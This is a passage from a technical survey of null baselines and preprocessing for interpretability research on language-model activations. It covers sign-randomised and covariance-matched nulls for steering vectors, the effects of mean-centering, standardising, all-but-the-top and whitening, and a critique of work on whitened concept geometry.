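| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The vector failed only against the sign-randomised null. The four draws that beat it there had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were similar to the tested vector rather than unrelated directions that worked as well.

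A short derivation shows why this happens. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i, let u be the direction of the average difference d̄, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference that lies along u. Shuffling multiplies each dᵢ by a random sign. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms average to zero, so the shuffled average of n pairs has a typical component along u of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. For the same reason, its typical length is rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing the component by the length gives the typical cosine with the real vector:

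A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The factor √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the overlap. In the three-pair example, A is 0.96 and the typical cosine is 0.92. For the sycophancy vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Luo and colleagues checked the formula on 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.979 with the simulated spreads. Every simulated spread was at least 0.44, but all the models were from the Qwen family.

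A² is also the share of the differences' squared length that lies along u, so the sign-randomised null is close to a covariance-matched null built from the pair differences without subtracting their mean. It includes the concept's own contribution, just as a covariance pooled over two classes includes the gap between them.

Contrasts with the most consistent pairs are affected most. The root mean square of the pᵢ is at least their average, ‖d̄‖, so A is at least ‖d̄‖/rms(‖dᵢ‖). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that in the datasets where steering worked worst, single differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector, because they pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled. The lower bound on A is below 0.25 for those datasets, but it approaches 1 when the pairs agree. If all the differences were identical,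 every nonzero shuffled vector would point exactly along the real one or exactly against it. After rescaling, about half the draws would tie with the real vector, and the p-value would be about 0.5 however well the steering worked.

### A valid test that cannot discriminate

A test is valid if it produces false positives no more often than its stated rate. For the sign-randomised null, this requires that the orientation of each pair would be arbitrary if the claimed association were absent. Overlap between the draws and the real vector doesn't make the test invalid, but it makes the test less likely to detect a real effect. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the failed result but interpreted it narrowly. The comparison did not establish that the vector is specific to sycophancy, but it also did not show that the vector has no effect.

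Many directions that are only loosely related to the real vector can have most of its effect, which makes it even harder to tell the vector apart from the draws. Across all 960 draws, directions whose cosine with the real vector was near 0 had 29% of its average effect, those near 0.3 had 73%, and those near 0.9 had 97%. Still, of the roughly 15 sign-randomised draws with a cosine of at least 0.9, only one had a larger effect than the real vector.

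Subtracting the average difference from each pair's difference before flipping the signs could reduce the overlap. In the three-pair example, every nonzero draw would then be perpendicular to the real vector. But the draws would no longer correspond to possible labellings, so the p-value would lose the guarantee of a permutation test. Continuing to permute the labels and reporting A with the cosines, as Luo and colleagues recommend, preserves that guarantee and shows how much the test could have detected.

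A direction that beats the sign-randomised null still needs a separate check that it represents the intended concept. In the pairs used to build the sycophancy vector, the sycophantic answer always began with "Yes" and the non-sycophantic one with "No". Beating the null would have shown that the two sides of the pairs differed consistently, but the difference could have been between "Yes" and "No" rather than in sycophancy.

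A separate experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this concern. They steered two models with vectors of this kind on questions where the user stated either a wrong or a correct belief, and scored the responses in two ways. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong but lowered it when the user was right. The vectors seem to make these models oppose the user in general. No choice of null directions would have revealed this, because the problem is in what the behaviour score measures.

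### Using both nulls together

Eftekharizadeh's experiments tested whether models use a planted cue when they explain their answers. They used both a covariance-matched null and a label-shuffled null because each tests a different explanation for the real direction's effect. If covariance-matched directions have the same effect, any direction with typical geometry may be enough to produce it. The fitting procedure may be enough if directions fitted to scrambled labels also have that effect.

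The two nulls disagreed in one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that a null reproduce clearly less than half of an effect. Scrambled labels reproduced more than that, so the result failed. The effect was also tiny, about 0.28% of the change produced by replacing the cue itself.

This comparison depends on how much each direction changed the activations. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, and the size of that part varies even between directions of length 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit along a label-shuffled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real one, so the failure wasn't due to larger edits. Covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large as the real ones but still had less effect. The label shuffle was also flawed because it changed more than the link between cue and activation. It scrambled each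 question separately, which produced combinations of answer options that were absent from the real data.

In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component along the cue direction with its value under a different cue passed against both the label-shuffled and covariance-matched nulls in all three runs. But the real edits were roughly three times as large as the label-shuffled ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. This difference in size could explain the larger effect, so the pass is weak evidence that the model uses the cue.

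## What do mean-centering and standardising repair?

Instead of matching random directions to the shape of the activations, a researcher can change the activations so that their shape causes less trouble. Mean-centering subtracts the common mean μ from every activation x:

x′ = x − μ

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a different second step for word embeddings. After subtracting the mean, they removed the D principal components with the most variance, u₁ to u_D:

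x″ = x′ − (u₁·x′)u₁ − … − (u_D·x′)u_D

"All-but-the-Top" suggests setting D to about d/100. The table shows the results of applying each operation to three of the earlier clouds with 1,000 coordinates, so D is 10.

| Cloud | Before | Centering | Standardising | All-but-the-top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate has mean 1 | Average cosine 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coordinate has standard deviation 10 | PR 110 | 110 | 1,000 | 990 |
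| All variance lies evenly in ten directions, each mixing all coordinates | PR 10 | 10 | About 10 | No variance left |

Centering removes only the common mean. Standardising also removes the unequal scale of the coordinates, but it can't flatten a dominant direction that runs through many coordinates, because it leaves the correlations between them in place. All-but-the-top can flatten such a direction, though in the last cloud it deletes all the data.

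### From 0.9 to zero

Two activations, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), from a cloud with mean (3, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.9, since their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10. Centering turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles, so their original similarity came entirely from the mean component that all the activations share.

Real models produce the same figure. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) prompted Mistral-7B with descriptions of 169 demographic groups. The mean of the resulting vectors was 0.95 times as long as the average vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.95², or 0.90. The median cosine measured at layer 17 was also 0.90.

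Averaging makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the deviations but not the mean. For two independent averages of n activations each, the expected raw cosine is about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ / n)

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares average text embeddings at successive times and finds raw cosines of about 0.96. The mean embedding has a length of only 0.32. If single embeddings have length 1, as is common, two unrelated texts would have an average cosine of 0.10, but two averages, each over 200 unrelated texts, would have a cosine of 0.96.

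Cluster centres are also averages, and *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centering reduced the average cosine between them from 0.362 to 0.002 in layer 6 of Pythia-160m. This matters for claims that a sparse autoencoder finds the same dictionary in every training run, because vectors that stay near the common mean look alike whatever features were learned. The paper describes the near-zero average as consistent with isotropically spread centres, but centering brings the average close to zero for almost any shape of cloud.

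### What centering leaves alone

Mean-centering doesn't change the cosines between difference-of-means vectors, because the common mean cancels in the subtraction. It also doesn't change the covariance, the participation ratio or the covariance-matched null for differences. Centering the activations therefore won't help explain a suspicious cosine of 0.3 between two such concept vectors.

Mu and Viswanath's results fit this. Their method raised the correlation with human ratings of word similarity by 1.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on analogies solved by adding and subtracting word vectors by only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath suggest that subtracting the vectors already cancels part of what their method removes.

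Standardising does change difference vectors, because it divides each coordinate by σᵢ. Probe weights are instead multiplied by σᵢ, because a probe computes w·x and xᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ, which makes the weight on zᵢ equal to wᵢσᵢ. Dividing both kinds of vector by σᵢ would give a meaningless cosine between a probe and a concept vector.

### Correcting the cosines instead of the vectors

Subtracting the average cosine, as Ethayarajh did, lowers every cosine in a layer by the same amount and so keeps the pairs in the same order, whereas subtracting the mean vector can reverse their order. Suppose the mean is (10, 0) and three of the activations are p = (10, 1), q = (10, 3) and r = (10, −0.5). The raw cosine of p with r is 0.989 and with q is 0.982, so p looks slightly closer to r. After centering, p and q point the same way (cosine 1), while p and r point in opposite directions (cosine −1).

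Jeong encountered this difference when comparing emotion vectors across twelve models. For each model, Jeong computed the cosine distances between 21 emotion vectors, then correlated these distances between models. Pairs of instruction-tuned models from five of the six families had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose activations had an average cosine of 0.997, had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven models.

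Jeong points out that subtracting each model's average cosine from its list and dividing by the list's spread cannot work as a remedy. Because the spread is positive, these steps preserve the order of the entries, so the rank correlation stays the same. The ordinary correlation also stays the same because the scaling factors cancel.

The argument is correct for linear changes to the list of similarities, but linear operations on the vectors themselves, such as centering or standardising, can change the result. Jeong had already subtracted the mean of all 21 emotions from each vector, so the common mean can't explain Gemma's low correlations. They could be due to a few high-variance coordinates, rounding error, or a lack of consistent emotion structure in that model. Jeong mentions all-but-the-top as a possible correction but did not try it, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

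### Evidence that the corrections help

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's activations over at least 200 sentences, then correlated the pairs' cosine similarities with the ratings in every layer of four models.

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Centering only | Large gains in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
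| Standardising | Improvement everywhere except BERT's early layers; the best method overall |
| All-but-the-top, seven components | Generally effective, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 stayed poor |
| Replacing values with their ranks within each vector | Improvement in all layers, often smaller than from the other methods |

Centering failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because the rogue dimensions there have a very high variance as well as a large mean. After standardising, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers did. This contradicts the conclusion of earlier work that late layers lose general word meaning and become specialised for prediction.

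Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions, because a better match with human ratings doesn't prove that the rogue dimensions are unimportant to the model. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had very little effect, so giving them less weight is reasonable in those layers. The result doesn't extend to massive activations in earlier layers, where zeroing a few values can make a model's performance collapse.

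Mean-centering can also change comparisons between models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compares the output vectors that different models assign to the same words. With raw cosines, one model's pattern of similarities was negatively correlated with every other model's. Subtracting each model's vocabulary mean raised the agreement across model families from 0.498 to 0.885.

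Centering is unusually well justified for output vectors. Adding the same vector to all of them changes every token's score by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the model's predictions don't depend on their mean. With residual stream activations, later layers may use the mean.

The gain is smaller in *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which uses regression to relate word similarities in models' behaviour to those in their hidden states. Centering raised the average share of variance explained from 0.503 to 0.587. Most of that gain came from the baseline predictors, which alone explained 0.493 before centering and 0.569 after. The extra contribution of one behavioural task, forced choice, rose from almost nothing (0.004) to a small but measurable 0.022.

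### When centering improves the wrong number

Robbani's study shows how a higher correlation can mislead. It tests whether groups that answer opinion surveys differently are also far apart in the model. Each group combines two attributes, such as age and party, and there are six types of combination. The table gives the correlation between survey distances and model distances at layer 17.

| Pairs compared | Raw | Centred |
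|---|---|---|
| All pairs pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Within age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Within education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Within race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centering raised the pooled correlation but lowered all three correlations within a type. Only 2,364 of the 14,196 possible pairs lie within a type. The rest compare groups of different types, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 30 to 49, whose prompts mention different attributes. Robbani concluded that centering aligned the scale of distances between types without sharpening the differences within them, and left the vectors uncentered for the rest of the study.

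That decision was sensible for Robbani's question, but the evidence against centering in general is weak. The drops are only 0.04 to 0.08 and occur in three of the six types, and Robbani reports no test of whether they exceed noise. The choice of mean may also have caused them. Each type has its own prompt wording, so it probably has its own mean, and subtracting the mean of all 169 groups would then leave each type with an offset. Subtracting a separate mean for each type would test this.

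Removing principal components is riskier because the researcher must choose how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing one component from RoBERTa worked better than removing seven, while no number significantly helped GPT-2's final layer. Delisle and Tan removed components from Pythia-160M's activations before training sparse autoencoders with two random seeds. The overlap between the autoencoders' top 50 features rose from 4% to 86% after removing one component, and was between 74% and 90% for every larger number up to 50. Removing seven or eight, as the d/100 rule suggests, therefore had little benefit over removing one.

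Mu and Viswanath found that the top components of word embeddings largely encode word frequency, so removing them could also remove a concept that overlaps with frequency, such as formality.

### Which mean should one subtract?

Mean-centering removes whatever the mean contains, so the choice of mean depends on the research question. In the study of agents' texts, subtracting the mean of the whole two-month period lowered the cosine between successive averages from 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Using a separate mean for each month, or removing a linear trend, lowered it further, to between 0.26 and 0.32. Monthly means also remove any shift between April and May, so a researcher interested in long-term change needs the overall mean, which keeps that shift in the data.

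Centering two conditions separately removes the difference between their means. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) avoids this when comparing a model under two instructions. It computes one mean and one scale for each site in the model from a set of reference prompts, and applies both unchanged under each instruction. Adler and colleagues predict activations and compare them with the real ones after subtracting each set's own mean, so their scores can't detect an error in the predicted offset.

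For a claim about one layer and token position, the mean should come from that layer and position, on prompts like those in the experiment. Subtracting a mean over all tokens of a general corpus does not remove what the task's prompts share, such as their format. Subtracting the mean of the task's prompts does, but it also removes part of the concept if most of those prompts express it. Using equal numbers of prompts from each side of the contrast keeps the mean from being closer to one side.

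When the data include attention-sink tokens, centering can create the kind of common component it is meant to remove. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that in models with strong massive activations, the mean is concentrated on the massive coordinates. Suppose ordinary activations have 4,096 coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first token of each 128-token text has a value of 10,000 in one coordinate. The overall mean in that coordinate is about 78. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token a value near −78 there, which raises the average cosine between ordinary tokens from 0 to about 0.6.

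The remedy is to estimate the mean without those tokens, which according to Sun and colleagues are almost always first tokens or delimiters. Dropping first tokens loses little, because Shi and colleagues found that their activations point in a nearly constant direction. But many experiments read the activation at a final full stop, which is a delimiter, and in those experiments the mean should come from final full stops too.

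The order of operations also matters if the analysis rescales vectors to length 1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) centres GPT-2's output vectors before rescaling them. Rescaling first would scale the common mean by a different factor in each vector, so subtracting a single vector could not remove it completely.

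### The same treatment for the null

The null needs the same preprocessing as the data. Suppose that raw activations have an average cosine of 0.9, and that centred ones have a participation ratio of 40, which gives chance cosines a standard deviation of about 0.16. A raw cosine of 0.9 would then be almost six standard deviations above a centred null, even though it is average for raw activations. Conversely, a centred cosine of 0.5 is more than three standard deviations above chance, but would look like strong separation against a null of raw pairs.

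For standardised data, one can draw random directions from the original covariance and then divide each coordinate by σᵢ. After all-but-the-top, the random draws also need the same components removed. Otherwise, most of their length may lie in directions that were removed from the real vectors. If those components held 80% of the variance, using the untreated draws would shrink chance cosines with a real vector to about √0.2, or 0.45, of their correct size. A true chance level of 0.16 would appear as 0.07, and ordinary overlap would start to look significant.

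Estimating the mean from few vectors also shifts the null away from zero. When k vectors of equal length are centred on their own average, they sum to zero, so the average cosine between them is exactly

−1 / (k − 1)

Subtracting the concepts' own mean gives unrelated concept vectors an expected cosine of about −0.05 for Jeong's 21 emotions, but −0.5 for three concepts, which would seem to oppose each other whatever they mean. Subtracting a mean estimated from m separate activations instead gives unrelated activations a positive expected cosine of 1/(m + 1), because they share the same estimated baseline. A null built from single draws centred on the true mean would miss both effects, so the simulation should draw as many vectors as the experiment used and estimate their mean in the same way. In a label-shuffled null, any mean that depends on the labels, such as a separate mean for each class,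 has to be recomputed after every shuffle.

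## What does whitening repair, and what does it create?

Standardising equalises the variances of the coordinates but leaves their correlations in place. Whitening removes those too. It subtracts the mean and applies a linear map W that gives the data identity covariance:

z = W(x − μ), where WΣWᵀ = I

Many matrices meet this condition. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, derives them by factorising the covariance as AAᵀ and taking W = A⁻¹. PCA whitening rotates the data onto their principal axes and divides each axis by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening then rotates the result back, which keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals:

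W = Σ^(−1/2) = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

The columns of U are the eigenvectors of Σ, and Λ holds its eigenvalues. The two versions differ only by a rotation, so they give identical cosines, and the choice between them matters only for analyses of individual coordinates.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and two concepts have the difference-of-means vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their raw cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The vectors have the same first coordinate and opposite second coordinates, and each coordinate is one standard deviation of the activations in size.

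A covariance-matched null would also show that 0.98 is unremarkable here, since about half of all pairs drawn from this covariance have an absolute cosine above it. But with so many cosines near 1, that null leaves little room for any pair to stand out. Whitening instead changes the vectors so that directions drawn from the data have a typical cosine of 1/√d and the isotropic null has the right spread. It corrects only the mean and covariance, so clusters and extreme values remain.

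### Activations and probes need opposite maps

The rule for standardising generalises: activation differences transform by Σ^(−1/2) and probe weights by Σ^(1/2). Substituting x = μ + Σ^(1/2)z into the probe's score shows the map for the weights:

w·x = w·μ + (Σ^(1/2)w)·z

In the two-coordinate example, take a probe with weights (0.1, 1).

| Treatment | Concept vector | Probe weights | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
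| None | (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 0.20 |
| Correct map for each | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Activation map for both | (1, 1) | (0.01, 1) | 0.71 |

The correct maps leave the dot product at 2, so moving an activation along the concept vector changes the probe's score by the same amount as before. The third row has no such interpretation. The probe here is Σ⁻¹ times the concept vector, which is the direction that linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard classifier, would choose for two classes whose means differ by the concept vector and whose within-class covariance is Σ. A probe and a difference-of-means vector can therefore have a low raw cosine even when both describe the same contrast.

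The rule also depends on which vectors Σ is computed from. Feucht notes that some methods use the covariance of activations, while others use the covariance of the model's output (unembedding) vectors. An output vector acts as a probe on the final activation. If Σ is the covariance of the output vectors, whitening multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2) and activations by Σ^(1/2).

### Amplified noise

Whitening multiplies an axis with variance λ by 1/√λ, so it magnifies the directions in which activations vary least. Sampling error makes the smallest estimated eigenvalues much too small. If we draw 5,000 activations from a 4,096-dimensional isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the sample eigenvalues will range from about 0.009 to 3.6. Whitening new activations from the same cloud with this estimate will make them anisotropic, with a variance of about 111 along one axis and 0.28 along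 another.

For independent Gaussian activations, new data whitened with a covariance estimated from n samples have a participation ratio of about

d(1 − d/n)

whatever the true covariance. With 5,000 samples this is about 740, and the typical chance cosine is 0.037 instead of 0.016. With 100,000 samples it is about 3,930, and the error is negligible. With fewer samples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero and the whitening matrix doesn't exist.

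Whitening can make a concept vector much noisier even when the covariance is known exactly. Suppose two classes differ by 10 along an axis with variance 100, and the total variance within each class is 1,000 over 4,096 dimensions. With 100 texts per class, the squared length of the noise in the difference of means averages 2 × 1,000/100 = 20, against 100 for the signal, so the estimate has a cosine of about 0.91 with the true direction. After whitening, the signal's squared length is 1 and the noise's is 2 × 4,096/100, or about 82, so the cosine drops to 0.11. Two concepts could therefore look unrelated after whitening only because their vectors have become mostly noise. Comparing each whitened vector with a second whitened estimate of the same concept would reveal this.

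The usual remedy is regularisation, which replaces Λ with Λ + εI. An axis with variance λ then has variance λ/(λ + ε) after whitening. Axes with variance well above ε are almost fully whitened, and no axis is multiplied by more than 1/√ε. A larger ε suppresses more noise but leaves more of the original anisotropy. The right ε depends on the scale of the activations, so setting it to a fraction of the average eigenvalue transfers more easily between models than using a fixed number.

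### Whitening before a bias test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether, for example, flower words are closer than insect words to pleasant words. Each flower or insect word is scored by its average cosine with a set of pleasant words minus its average cosine with unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) applied ZCA whitening before ten such tests in seven models, with ε set to 0.001.

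Whitening reduced mean pairwise cosines from a range of 0.059 (word2vec) to 0.997 (GPT-2) to a range of 0.001 to 0.040. Centering alone would also bring the means close to zero, so the standard deviation of the cosines is a better check of whether the whitened vectors are isotropic. In GPT-2, it was 0.042 after whitening, fairly close to the 0.036 expected for isotropic vectors with 768 coordinates.

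Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 48 kept their significance status, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Some effects changed sign.

| Test | Model | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments vs weapons, pleasantness | GPT-2 | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| Instruments vs weapons, pleasantness | RoBERTa trained with SimCSE | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| European-American vs African-American names, pleasantness | GloVe | 0.95 | 0.24 |
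| Male vs female names, career and family | word2vec | 1.89 | 1.81 |

Eight of the 12 lost effects were in the tests on race. Ono and colleagues interpret these lost effects as earlier overestimates. They interpret the gains in pleasantness tests as real associations that anisotropy had hidden, since people reliably associate weapons with unpleasantness. But the race tests are also modelled on associations found in people. By the same reasoning, whitening may have removed a real association in the race tests, as it seems to have done for weapons in the model trained with SimCSE, a method that spreads embeddings more evenly.

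Human similarity ratings give better evidence. In GPT-2, whitening raised the correlation between cosines and human ratings of word pairs from 0.263 to 0.620. In word2vec, which was already close to isotropic, it lowered the correlation from 0.686 to 0.661, and in BERT it lowered the correlation on sentence pairs from 0.633 to 0.578. Whitening helped most where the raw cosines matched the ratings poorly. These results compare only raw and whitened vectors, so they don't show whether a simpler correction would have been enough for GPT-2. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting bias results both with and without whitening, which is sensible when neither version is known to be right.

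### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to whiten. A token's score is the dot product of the final activation λ with the token's output vector γ. If we replace every γ by Aγ and every λ by A^(−T)λ, where A is any invertible matrix and A^(−T) is its inverse transpose, every score stays the same. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angles between its vectors, so we need some other principle to choose an inner product.

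Their principle is that concepts which can vary freely should be orthogonal. A word's language and the sex of the person it refers to are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are independent. This leads to the causal inner product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

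Park and colleagues' causal inner product equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the output vectors. Their principle that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal doesn't fully determine this inner product. It leaves one positive constant per dimension free, and they set all of these to 1 because they had no reason to prefer other values.

In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this product. The exceptions formed groups, such as the ten concepts involving verb forms. Shared words, rather than semantic structure, could produce much of this grouping. For example, if the vectors from base form to "-ing" form and from base form to past tense use the same verbs, both subtract the same base forms, which alone gives an expected cosine of about 1/2.

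A second paper, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories. If a vector represents "animal", adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. From this requirement the paper proves that the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent:

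ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a component orthogonal to it, so the "mammal" and "animal" vectors are not orthogonal to each other. The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that the cosine between a parent category's vector and the component added by its subcategory was close to zero, as predicted.

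### Opposite emotions and nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on cases where the pattern should not appear. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although the researchers expected opposites to have negative values. Categories made of arbitrary words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", produced the same kind of plot as animals did. So did real categories when the output vectors came from an untrained model. The researchers concluded that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything orthogonal.

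Their argument is exact when the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long. Take six tokens, a to f, and invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, with a subcategory "lant" containing only a. In the whitened coordinates, the vectors are averages of their tokens:

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

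lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The dot products of blegg with lant and with itself are both 1/3. The parent, blegg, is therefore orthogonal to the difference between its child, lant, and itself, even though the categories are meaningless. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than there are dimensions, but Golechha and colleagues argue that the result still holds approximately, because random vectors in d dimensions have cosines of only about 1/√d.

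That last step is incomplete. If the parent and child vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −1/√2, about −0.71, because the difference contains the parent with a minus sign. High dimension alone would therefore break the predicted pattern. Set inclusion produces the pattern in the blegg example. Every lant is also a blegg, so the child's tokens contribute to the parent's vector.

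### The reply and its controls

Park replied on the forum where the critique appeared, agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and pointed to a revised version with three comparisons. The table gives the cosine between the parent and the difference.

| Vectors | Estimated from all words | Estimated from separate random samples of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Real categories | Near 0 | Near 0 |
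| Real categories, random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Output vectors shuffled among words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The random-parent control is easy to pass, since unrelated vectors give about −0.71 from the arithmetic alone, but it rules out high dimension as the whole explanation. The shuffled control is stricter because it keeps the set inclusion and destroys the meaning. With all words included, shuffled vectors were just as orthogonal as real ones, which confirms the critics' main point about the original evidence.

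The second column is the better answer to the critique. Drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category breaks the inclusion, because some of the child's words are now missing from the parent's sample. For perpendicular token vectors, we can calculate the expected cosine. If the parent has r times as many words as the child, it is about

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This is −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3, close to the shuffled result. Real categories stay near zero because their words share a component, so two samples of animal words give similar vectors.

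A held-out test supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The held-out words scored near 1, the value for a perfect representation, and random words scored near 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored near 0. A nonsense category should fail this test, even though it passes when the plot shows the same words used to determine the axes.

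So trained output vectors have consistent category directions that whitening didn't create. The evidence for a hierarchy is weaker. If category vectors were simple averages and a parent's words were divided among its children, the dot product in the prediction would have a size-weighted average of zero across the children, whatever the words meant. Evidence for a hierarchy therefore has to come from how close each child's dot product is to zero. In a related test, adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06 on average. But the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, and a shift of that size changes the odds by a factor of more than three.

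The dispute about emotions depends partly on what the axes mean. Park also estimated a vector for joy and found that its cosine with sadness was 0.22. A positive value is reasonable, since a passage about feelings makes both sad and joyful words more likely. Park's other figure adds little. It is a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference of sadness and joy, reported as a sign that the two are not orthogonal, but the cosine would be 0.71 even if the sadness and joy vectors were unrelated and equal in length.

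The critics also objected to the claim that categories form polytopes with one corner per member, because a few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a polytope too. This objection still stands. Park answered that the theory predicts tokens concentrated at the corners, but acknowledged that real tokens are somewhat dispersed.

The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical structures (every group is a monoid, for example) and did not find the predicted orthogonality. The names of those concepts span several tokens, and their vectors came from activations on whole texts, so this is a test of how far the result extends rather than a replication. Park and colleagues state that their whitening applies only to the final layer, so their theory does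 not justify using it on activations from a middle layer.

### Real eigenvalues with random eigenvectors

If whitening improves a result, the improvement could come from the particular directions it rescales or merely from damping a few large ones. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, separated these explanations with a matched-spectrum null. They kept the eigenvalues Λ of the output vectors' covariance and replaced its eigenvectors with a random rotation V:

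Σ_fake = VΛVᵀ

Whitening with Σ_fake stretches and shrinks the space by the same factors, but along arbitrary axes.

The method predicted a concept's vector in one language from its vector in another. It whitened the source vector, rotated it into the target language's whitened space, undid the whitening, and measured the cosine between the result and the real target vector. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the same procedure without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference).

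Whitening raised the average cosine by only 0.0009 with real eigenvectors and 0.0010 with random ones. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from the eigenvalues, but there is hardly any benefit to explain. Two details could have hidden an effect. They added 0.1 to every eigenvalue, and if that is large compared with the eigenvalues, both maps do almost nothing. The formula also applies Σ^(−1/2) to the concept vector. When Σ describes output vectors, this is right for concept vectors computed from output vectors but wrong for those computed from activations. The main text describes the concept vectors as activation differences, while an appendix describes them as computed from the output vectors. The result is therefore evidence against a practical gain in this task, but it does not test whether freely varying concepts are orthogonal.

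The null is useful well beyond this case, because a gain that remains when random eigenvectors replace the real ones can't be evidence that the real ones have meaning.

### Do concepts favour low-variance directions?

While computing these eigenvectors, Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept vectors from the final layer's activations lay mostly along the low-variance ones. They ordered the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and plotted the cumulative share of a vector's squared length against the cumulative share of variance. Their score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, which is negative when the vector is weighted toward low-variance directions. The score was negative in all 17 models, with an average of −0.28.

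Zero is the wrong baseline for isotropic directions. A vector lies on the diagonal, with a score of zero, when its squared length is spread across the axes in proportion to their variance, as in a covariance-matched draw. An isotropic vector spreads its length equally across the axes, so it also falls below the diagonal. In the nine Qwen models, isotropic directions scored −0.16 to −0.21 and concept vectors scored −0.22 to −0.40. The concept vectors in these models do favor low-variance directions, but less than their raw scores suggest.

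A second measure, which includes the isotropic comparison for every model, is the cumulative share of variance at which the curve reaches half of the vector's squared length. A higher value means that more of the vector's length lies in low-variance directions.

| Model | Concept vectors | Isotropic directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.964 | 0.796 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
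| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |

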